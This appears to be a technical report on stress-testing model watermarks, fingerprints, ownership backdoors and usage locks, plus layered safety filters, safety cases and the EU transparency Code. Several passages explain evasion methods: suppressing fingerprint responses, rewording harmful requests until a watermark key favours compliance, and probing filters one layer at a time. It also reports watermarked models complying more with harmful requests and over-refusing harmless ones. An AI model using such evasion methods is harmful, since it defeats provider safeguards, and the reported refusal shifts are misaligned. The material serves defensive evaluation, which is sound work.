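The noisy versions are the new part. Many removal attacks search for any pattern that sets off the mark, then train the model to ignore it. If only a nearly exact patch sets off the mark, the search has fewer patterns to find.

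The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The marked model classified 92.8% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 93.2% for an unmarked model, and gave every trigger image the chosen label. After each of three attacks that search for the pattern, it still gave that label to about 98% or more of the trigger images. Without the noisy versions, that share fell to between 3% and 8% after the same attacks. Fine-tuning and pruning weakened the mark only at settings that also badly damaged the model's accuracy.

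Qiu and colleagues attribute this durability to the narrowness of the trigger, but their comparison with ten earlier marks suggests that a narrow trigger isn't enough. One of those marks, ISSBA, tolerated almost as little noise as theirs, yet one of the attacks cut its success rate to 4%.

The evaluation mostly used existing attacks, and it also included an attacker who knows the design and adds noise to every input. The noise cut the mark's success rate to 15%, but also cut ordinary accuracy to 63%. The evaluation left out distillation because distilling a model takes far more resources than modifying weights the attacker already has. That reasoning applies better to a thief who only wants a working model than to one who wants a model nobody can trace.

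*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why trigger marks often vanish in distillation. The copier's queries resemble ordinary data and don't contain the trigger, so the new model isn't trained to give the secret response. DeepTracer therefore builds each trigger image from shrunken pictures of four ordinary classes, so that a copy that learns the ordinary task tends to learn the mark too. The developer also makes a trial copy of the marked model and keeps only the triggers that work on the trial copy and fail on an unmarked model. Yang and colleagues report that their mark survived several copying attacks better than earlier marks did, again on image classifiers.

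A host has more room to hide a secret response in a language model than in an image classifier, because a language model can express the same answer in many ways. An image classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, so a host who changes its answers makes the product worse. Qiu and colleagues marked two small text classifiers but ran their main removal tests on images. Neither study shows how its mark would perform in a large language model.

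### Ten language-model schemes under attack

A fingerprinting method called RoFL starts with a random string of tokens and records the model's answer. It then adjusts the string until the original model and several models derived from it all give that answer. To test a suspect model, the developer sends it the string and compares its answer with the recorded one. The method doesn't change the weights, so it can't make the model worse.

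Nasery and colleagues attacked RoFL and nine other schemes, most of which are ownership marks because they insert something into the weights. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They assumed that the attacker hosts a stolen model and knows the method but not the secret questions, and that the owner can only send questions and read the answers. They also assumed that the attacker has no other model of equal quality, since anyone who did would have little reason to steal this one.

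In the paper's summary of results, the attacks evaded 100% of checks for eight of the ten schemes, 94% for EditMF and 65% for the tenth. The abstract calls this a complete bypass of all ten, which overstates the last two results. The attacks usually reduced the model's performance on four standard tests by less than 10%, and often by almost nothing.

Six of the schemes rely on the model repeating a memorised answer. A host can suppress such answers, especially since the model tends to give them with unusual confidence. RoFL and two others use questions that look like gibberish, so a host can refuse them with little effect on ordinary customers. The most resistant scheme puts a statistical pattern, called a green-list watermark, into answers on one subject, such as health. The pattern also leaked into text on other subjects, which helped the attackers learn part of it.

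The 65% figure understates the scheme's strength because it counts individual questions. The remaining 35% of answers still passed a test that an unrelated model should pass about 1% of the time. If the test is well calibrated, an owner who sent 100 questions would expect about 35 positive results from the stolen model and one from an unrelated model. Nasery and colleagues note that repeated questions could strengthen the evidence, but that the host might work out their subject and block it.

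Evasion also depends on how strictly the owner compares answers. Against one of the memorised-answer schemes, the simplest attack evaded 80% of checks when the response had to begin with the secret text, but only 38% when a keyword anywhere in the response was enough. A stronger attack evaded 87.5% of checks under the looser rule. Looser matching makes evasion harder but makes it easier to wrongly accuse an unrelated model.

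Some of the researchers helped design one of the ten schemes, so the evaluation is independent for the other nine. The evaluation doesn't cover methods that examine the weights directly. If a suspect model can be downloaded, an owner can compare its weights with the original's, using statistics that stay the same when someone reorders the neurons. Liu and colleagues say these comparisons are typically weak after distillation or merging, unless the method specifically allows for these changes.

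### Output watermarks trained into open weights

Users of open weights can skip a watermarking step during generation, so developers have tried to train the watermark into the weights, so that ordinary generation produces marked text. One method adjusts a model's probabilities to favour green tokens, then trains a second copy of the model to imitate the adjusted probabilities. The copy then favours green tokens without any adjustment during generation, and the usual detector works on its output.

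Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested this method on Llama 2 7B. They also tested GaussMark, which adds a secret random pattern directly to some of the weights. After each change to the model, they generated 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of passages in which the detector found the mark, at a false positive rate of 5%.

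| Change to the weights | Green list learned by imitation | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

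Compression and pruning are designed to keep the model's behaviour the same, so they also preserve the mark. Fine-tuning changes the behaviour, and training on unmarked web text teaches the model to write without the watermark. The fine-tuning figures in the table come from updating every weight. Training only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute, weakened the mark less. After 2,500 steps on maths, the green-list mark was at 99%, but the same number of steps on web text cut it to 52%.

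More training on marked text helps a watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a much smaller model, based on GPT-2, to produce the watermark using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found 84% of marked passages, compared with 73% for the version with less training. Doing this for a large model would be expensive, and this test doesn't show how well the gain would carry over.

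Newer marks last longer, but further training can still weaken them. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that every mark tested weakened as Llama 2 7B was trained further on web text, although the paper's new mark remained easier to detect than GaussMark and two others. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a way to train marks that better survive merging, which earlier work had not directly addressed. Further training and merging are ordinary changes, so a company could erase a mark just by adapting a model to its own documents.

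### A lock made of missing weights

A usage key has to keep a model useless even after someone modifies it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, found that fine-tuning could defeat three earlier locks. After they adapted locked image classifiers to new tasks, users without the key got 76% to 93% accuracy. Their own scheme, AdaLoc, works like this:

1. The developer ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and selects the top 5%.
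2. The developer saves the selected weights as the key and replaces them with zeros in the distributed copy.
3. A permitted user writes the saved values back, which restores the model.
4. For later updates, the developer changes only the weights in the key, so users need a new key but not a new copy of everything else.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the image classifier ResNet-152 reached 88.9% accuracy with the key and 1.0% without it, the same as guessing. BERT, a small language model, sorted news articles into four topics with 87.2% accuracy with the key and 25.3% without it. The restriction on updates sometimes lowered accuracy for permitted users. On one test of sentiment in tweets, accuracy was 66.2% with the restriction and 74.5% when every weight could change.

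Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who fine-tuned the locked model on up to 20% of the relevant data. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacker recovered at most 28.3% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for permitted users. The corresponding figures were 26.6% and 91.3% for CIFAR-10, and 6.1% and 88.9% for CIFAR-100.

The recovery figures look too low to be a good measure of the lock's strength. A fifth of the Fashion-MNIST training set is about 12,000 images, and a small network trained from scratch on that many would normally score far above 28%. Either the attack was poorly tuned, or the locked weights were a worse starting point than random ones. A fair test would compare the attacker's result with the results of training from scratch and of fine-tuning a public model.

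Wang and colleagues relied on an analysis of an earlier lock instead of running new distillation or pruning attacks. They also left out attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key, although by Kerckhoffs's principle a tester should assume the attacker knows the rule. Even without knowing it, an attacker can see which weights are missing because they are set to zero.

All these tests used models that sort images or text into categories. Wang and colleagues warn that abilities may be more spread out in models that generate text, so a small key might not lock them reliably. A partly recovered language model might also still write passable emails or code, whereas a classifier that guesses at random is useless. The key could also be too large for a device's secure memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 5% of the weights is about 400 million values, or 800 megabytes at two bytes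 each. Wang and colleagues give about 10 megabytes as the typical secure memory available to trusted applications on a device.

The key also stops protecting the model once a permitted user has restored the weights on an ordinary computer, because anyone can then copy the restored model and run it without the key. Keeping the key inside secure hardware would prevent this only as long as the hardware stays secure, and Wang and colleagues exclude attacks on the hardware. A new key can protect later versions of the model but can't relock a copy that has already been unlocked. If every customer has the same key, a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. To trace a leak, the developer would need to put a different ownership mark in each customer's copy, and customers might compare copies to find the marks.

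### Evidence in a licence dispute

An unmarked model will sometimes give a trigger image the owner's secret label by chance. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, Yang and colleagues found that an unmarked model did this for 12.6% of one earlier scheme's trigger images. An owner can avoid most false identifications by requiring, say, 80 matches out of 100. But if all 100 images carry the same patch, the matches aren't independent evidence, because a model that happens to react to the patch may do so every time.

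The owner therefore has to measure the rate of false accusations across models. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the owner would need to test about 300 independently trained models without a false match. The sample should include models with the same architecture and similar training data, because they are the most likely to behave alike. Checking the triggers against a single unmarked model, as in DeepTracer's selection step, can't establish this rate.

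A matching answer also doesn't show who had the model first. Anyone with a copy can look for its odd responses and present them as a fingerprint. Qiu and colleagues argue that only the real owner could produce a clean version of the model, but they didn't test this. If the thief's fingerprint is a natural quirk of the model, the owner's clean version might well share it, and both ownership claims would appear to hold.

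Chain & Hash, one of the ten schemes that Nasery and colleagues attacked, uses a cryptographic chain to choose the secret answers, which makes it harder to invent a claim afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the chain selects each of ten answers from 256 words, and that three matches count as proof of ownership. An unrelated model that is equally likely to give any of the words would match three or more answers about seven times in a million. But a dishonest claimant who could try a million secret keys after seeing the model's answers would expect to find about seven that appear to prove ownership. The owner should therefore deposit a dated cryptographic commitment to the questions, answers and matching rule before releasing the model.

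The verifier who runs the test can also cheat. A verifier who sides with the suspect can reveal the questions in advance so that the host can block them. One who sides with the accuser can drop failed questions or loosen the matching rule after seeing the answers. The commitment makes later changes visible, and a court could have two verifiers draw different questions at random and publish every result. The questions can also run out, because a host can record each one and block it next time.

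Even a genuine match may not prove that a competitor copied the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues describe a variant of the imitation method, from earlier research, in which a model learns a watermark just by training on marked text. A competitor whose model produces marked text may therefore have only trained on the owner's outputs, which a licence may treat differently from copying the weights. Comparing the two models' weights could help distinguish these cases. An expert who receives the suspect's files under seal can make that comparison, and can also put the secret questions to the model without the host's filters.

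## Turning test results into designs and assurance

When an attack succeeds, the provider has to find out why before deciding what to change. A software error needs a repair, and a classifier with a blind spot may need retraining. Other weaknesses are inherent in the design, and the provider may have to promise less about what the mechanism can do. OpenAI's textGrain, a text watermark released in October 2026, has such a weakness. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that the detector found the mark in 92% of 400-token passages, but in only 66% after testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and in 17% after they replaced up to 25%. As with the green list, one new word can disturb the mark at several positions, and a stronger mark leaves the model less freedom to vary its wording. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT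 texts in EU, but there’s a catch*, OpenAI is initially limiting the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because of these results.

A provider can also decide before testing how it will respond to each result. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) proposes a method in which the provider writes rules for different kinds of prompt, a list of permitted watermark algorithms, and thresholds ("gates") for detection, quality and robustness. Before release, a search generates, attacks and scores watermarked text to find settings that meet each rule. After release, a monitor identifies which rule a prompt triggers and applies the settings that passed for that rule. The monitor also needs testing, because a user who causes it to misclassify a prompt may get settings meant for a different kind of prompt.

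### Attacking the layers together

Providers often respond to a successful attack by adding another layer. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they share a weakness and miss exactly the same attacks, they still miss 10%. In general,

share that both miss = (share that filter A misses) × (share of those that filter B also misses)

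Testers have to measure how often the second filter misses attacks that got past the first. If filter A lets through 100 of 1,000 attacks, they should run those 100 against filter B. If B stops 90 of them, the pair misses 1% of the original attacks. If B stops only 40, the pair misses 6%, even if B stops 90% of attacks overall.

This calculation covers only a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker will look for a request that passes both filters, and the same disguise may work on both if they are language models trained on similar examples. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system as well as its parts.

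Testers should also check whether the system reveals which layer stopped a request. Suppose a system has two filters that react to different parts of the request, and each lets through 1% of wordings. An attacker who learns only whether the whole request succeeded needs about 10,000 attempts on average. One who can tell the filters apart can get past the first in about 100 attempts, keep that part of the wording, and get past the second in about 100 more. A different error message or a longer delay is enough to reveal which filter stopped the request. The provider can make every refusal look the same, but honest users then learn less about what went wrong.

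Adding a second filter also increases wrongful blocks if either filter can block a request on its own. If each filter independently flags 1% of legitimate requests and misses 10% of attacks, a system that blocks whatever either filter flags will wrongly block about 2% of legitimate requests and miss 1% of attacks. Blocking only what both filters flag cuts wrongful blocks to 0.01%, but the system then misses 19% of attacks, because an attacker has to fool only one filter.

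For images, signed metadata and a watermark work well together in ordinary use because they fail for different reasons. Suppose metadata survives 40% of the ways people share pictures and the watermark survives 95%. If their failures are independent, at least one survives 97% of the time. But someone who redraws the picture with another image model can defeat both at once, because the new file lacks the original metadata and may also lack the watermark.

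### When one mechanism disturbs another

A new mechanism can also make an existing one less reliable. In September 2026, the security company Lasso reported in *The Provenance Tax*, by Andrea Siposova, that a text watermark can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. Press coverage, including Hale's *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (2026), presented this as a security problem.

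Siposova sent the same harmful requests to six open-weight models with and without SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses for Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude. Хакер's *Из-за водяных знаков LLM могут стать уязвимее к промпт-инжектам* (2026) reports that some models complied more often with the watermark on, particularly when the attack used prompt injection. The effect varied with the model and the watermark's secret key.

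The watermark also changed how models used software tools. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, describes a comparison of models with and without the watermark, using the same inputs and random seeds at three levels of randomness. Six of seven models scored lower on one kind of task with the watermark on. Small changes in wording that rarely matter to a reader could do real damage in a tool call if they alter an account number or file path.

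This does not contradict SynthID-Text's guarantee that it preserves the model's probabilities, because that guarantee is an average over possible keys. A model might begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time. In a one-round tournament, the chance of "Sure" rises to 9.75% if the key gives that word the higher mark, falls to 0.25% if "Sorry" has the higher mark, and stays at 5% if the marks are equal. The average over the four equally likely combinations of marks is still 5%. But a provider uses particular keys, and a given key gives each word the same mark whenever the preceding tokens are the same. An attacker can therefore keep rewording a request until the key favours "Sure".

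An overall score can hide changes in which requests a watermarked model refuses, so Lasso Security also counts how often the marked and unmarked runs disagree. If, in 1,000 requests, the watermark turns 40 refusals into compliance and 38 cases of compliance into refusals, the total number of refusals changes by only two, but an attacker gets answers to 40 requests that were refused before. Some disagreement is normal when a model samples words at random, so a fair test also needs to measure this variation. Lasso reports that, on some models, adding the watermark changed behaviour more than adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

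Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it gains from such findings. Siposova did not test Claude, and she does not conclude that watermarks make models unsafe. However, university researchers had already found similar effects with other watermarks. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested the green-list scheme and a Gumbel watermark, which uses a key to generate the random numbers that select each token. With Qwen2-7B, unsafe answers rose by 1.2% under the green list and 3.9% under Gumbel, while refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0% and 9.1%. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but mainly because it refused more requests overall, and its refusals of harmless requests rose by a reported 14.2% and 43.5%. A test that used only harmful requests would have missed those extra refusals and shown only an improvement.

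Verma and colleagues also tested a repair in which the system generates two to four watermarked answers and a separate model picks the one it rates as most truthful, safe and helpful. This largely restored the original behaviour without making the watermark harder to detect, but it requires more computation. The researchers also had to alter the Gumbel watermark, because it otherwise produces the same answer every time for a given prompt and seed. The altered version is no longer guaranteed to preserve the model's average probabilities exactly.

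Providers should therefore test refusals and tool use on the finished product, with the watermark on. Siposova recommends separate attack tests after a developer enables SynthID-Text. Because the watermark's effect depends on the key, these tests are worth repeating when the key changes. A provider could also leave the watermark off where it serves little purpose. According to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (2026), European Commission guidelines exempt source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters from marking. This exemption may cover some tool calls, but perhaps not one that contains a long email.

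### Designing for repair

Even a well-tested mechanism may fail after release, so the provider should plan how to replace its parts. If a watermark key leaks, a new key protects new text, but people will keep sharing text that carries the old mark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the published version of SynthID-Text carries no payload. The detector therefore can't identify the right key from the text and has to try them all. With twelve keys and a false positive rate of 0.1% for each, the overall rate could reach about 1.2%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the provider would have to lower the rate for each key to about 0.008%. For a detector that uses *z* scores, this means raising the threshold from about 3.1 to 3.8, so the detector will miss more short texts.

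Keeping the old key also allows forgery, because someone who has it can write new text that seems to date from before the leak. The provider should treat a match with a leaked key as weak evidence unless something else, such as a dated copy, shows that the text existed before the leak.

Replacing the detector is easier, because the provider can rescore old text without changing it. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, list the scoring method as a separate part of the system's design. The score can be a simple mean or a Bayesian score, which compares how well the text fits being marked with how well it fits being unmarked. Before switching, the provider should test the new detector on an archive of old marked content and on unmarked content, to check that it still detects old marks and doesn't add false positives.

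For a hosted model, the damage from a breach depends partly on how quickly the provider notices and repairs it:

uses of an attack ≈ uses per day × (days until the provider notices + days until the repair)

If people use a new jailbreak 200 times a day, and the provider takes nine days to notice it and three more to fix it, the total will be about 2,400 uses. Halving the repair time would prevent 300 of those uses, and halving the time to notice would prevent 900. A provider can measure both times in a drill where a trusted team carries out an attack without warning the staff who look for misuse.

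Releasing a model to a few users first limits how many people can exploit a weakness early on, but it also lowers the chance that someone in the group will find it. If one user in 100,000 would discover a particular attack, a trial with 10,000 ordinary users has only about a 10% chance of including one. The provider should therefore invite skilled attackers into the early group and decide in advance which results would prevent a wider release.

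None of this works the same way for open weights. The developer cannot recall existing copies, so any testing that could prevent the release has to happen before the upload. A developer can first host the model for several months and study the attacks that users try. This would reveal weaknesses in how the model handles prompts, but not how well its safeguards survive changes to the weights. The developer has to test that by tampering with the weights of a private copy.

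### Building a claim from the evidence

To show that a model is safe enough to release, a developer has to connect test results to a claim about harm. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards divide this work into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, justifying that decision.

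A safety case sets out such a justification as a structured argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer's testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort would deter misuse. Testing continues after release, so the estimate of risk changes as people find new attacks. The paper offers this as one possible way to justify a release.

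The following example uses the same approach with invented numbers. A developer claims that, over the next year, its hosted model will lead to at most 15 additional successful ransomware attacks on small businesses by people without specialist skills.

1. *Threat model.* About 1,000 such people will try. Each has a few weeks and a few hundred dollars, and can use published jailbreaks.
2. *Risk without safeguards.* Without the model, 2% would succeed. With an unguarded version, 10% would. The unguarded model would therefore add 80 successful attacks.
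3. *Test result.* Testers with similar resources needed a median of 40 hours to get useful help with every stage of an attack, including time lost to closed accounts.
4. *Effect on attackers.* The developer estimates that 90% would give up rather than spend 40 extra hours. The remaining 100 people would carry out eight additional successful attacks.
5. *Failures after release.* Public jailbreaks will leave the model effectively unguarded for ten days in the year, which raises the total to about ten.
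6. *Residual risk.* Ten additional attacks remain, which is below the limit of 15.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Testers can measure how long an evasion takes, but they can't easily measure how many criminals the delay would discourage. If only half gave up, the total would rise to about 41, well above the limit. If the time without effective safeguards doubled to 20 days, the total would rise only to about 12. The developer would therefore do better to look for evidence of how many criminals would persist than to refine its estimate of repair times. It could use account records to see when people stop trying, but not whether they had moved to another model.

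The third premise has a related problem, because an attacker may be able to buy a working jailbreak from somebody else. The seller would then have spent the 40 hours, and each buyer would spend only money. If such sales stay private, the developer may not notice them, and so may not count them as failures in step five.

The fifth step is different for open weights. If someone removed the safeguards after 30 days and shared the modified model, it would be available without safeguards for the other 335 days of the year. Under the same assumptions, there would be about 74 additional attacks in total. A developer could not reduce this number by promising to respond faster.

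Such numbers can look more precise than they are, and a developer can adjust them until the total falls below its limit. Publishing the calculation gives some protection, because outsiders can replace a figure they distrust and see whether the conclusion changes. The developer should also set the limit before it knows the result. Neither step helps if the threat model leaves out the people who would do the most harm.

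### The EU Code of Practice

For watermarks, some of these choices now have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes a voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, that helps providers show they meet this duty. The duty took effect on 2 August, and systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reports that authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

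The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) states that signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to Search Engine Journal. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the part on marking and detection. Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess led the work on that part.

For most images, audio and video, signatories must use at least two layers: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The same applies to text in a file format that can hold metadata, such as a PDF. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Very short text is exempt, but signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though detection may be less reliable. They may also keep fingerprints or logs of their outputs, but these aren't enough by themselves.

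Signatories must measure error rates on content of varied length, size, diversity and meaning. The samples should include both their own marked output and other content and, as far as possible, exclude content used to develop the system. Robustness tests cover ordinary processing and deliberate attacks. The Code's list of ordinary processing includes replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back, which are among the changes that damage text watermarks most. A watermark whose detection rate falls to 17% after synonym replacement would seem to fail the robustness requirement, but signatories have to meet it only "to the extent technically feasible" and in line with the state of the art.

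Signatories must assess resilience to deliberate copying, removal, regeneration and modification. They choose plausible threats based on the type of content, the type of mark and how the content will spread. Under the Code, a system succeeds if it can detect that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent the content's origin. This criterion suits forgery better than removal, because a removed watermark may leave nothing for the detector to examine. Signatories must also use the same performance measures as in ordinary tests. These should reveal missed marks if signatories report detection rates after each attack.

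The Code leaves several important decisions to the provider.

| Subject | What signatories must do | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Demonstrate low rates on varied content | What counts as low, and at which threshold |
| Attacks | Assess resilience to plausible malicious behaviour | Which attackers are plausible, their budget and the pass mark |
| Benchmarks | Test before release and regularly afterwards, and report performance | Which internal benchmarks to use until recognised ones exist |
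| Testers | Give market authorities documents and access when they make a reasoned request | Whether independent experts take part in the tests |
| Text detectors | Give verified experts access | Whether to exclude the general public for now |

Desmarais points out that there is no clear legal benchmark for how well a text watermark must work. There are good reasons not to set one too early, since methods are changing quickly and a single pass mark could encourage providers to optimise for one test. Google has also warned that further rules could harm Europe's competitiveness, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Without common tests, however, two providers can both report a 95% detection rate while using different text lengths, attacks and false positive rates. The Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and could use a review to adopt shared benchmarks.

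The Code's rules for detectors address the problem that detectors help attackers as well as honest users. Where the general public may see the content, signatories must normally offer the public a detector. Until better methods exist, they may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, who get free access with no limit on requests. But the Code also encourages rate limits as a defence, and an unlimited expert account would be very useful to someone trying to remove a mark. Providers will need other safeguards for these accounts, such as watching for thousands of small variations of the same text.

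The Code also aims to keep old marks detectable. A signatory that retires a detector must replace it with one that works at least as well and still reads content marked earlier. If it stops offering its own detector without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business, it must give the detector to the authorities. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to check content from several providers. They may do this with a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the right detector. The Code requires that the signpost not weaken other watermarks, but it could still reveal to an attacker which watermark to remove, so testers should check the signpost and the watermark together.

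Signatories may add forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI generation when the mark is gone. According to the Code, these detectors are not mature enough to meet its requirements.

### Who should test, and with what access

Outside testers can correct for a provider's wish to see its mechanism pass, but only if they have enough access to check the provider's claims. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) shows how difficult checking is without that access. The researchers queried three Claude models between 6 and 13 September 2026. Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.1 had a watermark. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 served as unmarked controls because Anthropic's list showed no text watermark for them.

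By 8 November, the same list showed both controls as marked, and the researchers queried them again. They had no key to confirm either status, and they didn't know how many preceding tokens the watermark used or how Anthropic scheduled its keys. On their own computer, however, they could run a model with SynthID-Text on or off and check whether their method detected the difference.

A better audit would give the testers two otherwise identical versions of the hosted model, one with the watermark and one without, and hide which was which. They could measure how the watermark changes quality, refusals and tool use. They would test detection by submitting marked, edited and unmarked texts to the provider's detector, with the correct labels sealed until the end. The provider would have to keep the model, key and threshold fixed during the test, or record every change. The testers would also need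 permission to attack the system without losing their accounts, and the right to publish a poor result after the provider has had time to repair any dangerous weakness.

A tester with this access might leak a key, use a detector to perfect a removal tool, or see private conversations while examining how the provider links accounts. A criminal might also apply for access as an independent researcher. The provider can reduce these risks by keeping the key on its own server, recording every query, and removing personal data. It can also create a separate key for the audit and retire it afterwards, so that a leak wouldn't expose ordinary users' text. But tests with an audit key can't measure how the production key affects refusals or tool calls, so authorised testers would need to run those checks on the real configuration inside the provider's systems.

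Giving testers less detail also protects the mechanism, but it weakens the test. Testers who see only the overall detection rate for each batch of 500 texts have little help in choosing which words to change. But they also can't develop the strongest adaptive attacks or tell whether errors fall mainly on one language or style. One solution is to let a small vetted team see detailed scores and look for attacks, while a larger group measures error rates from summary results. The small team's findings may be too dangerous to publish in full, but the team can still report the kind of attack, the resources required, and how often the attack succeeded.

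A provider that chooses its testers, pays them and can cancel their next contract has considerable influence over them, even if it never edits a report. It can reduce this influence by agreeing on the fee and the right to publish before testing starts, and by letting a regulator or research body choose some of the testers. The EU Code allows but doesn't require independent experts to take part, so a signatory can meet its testing commitment with internal benchmarks, subject to review by the authorities.
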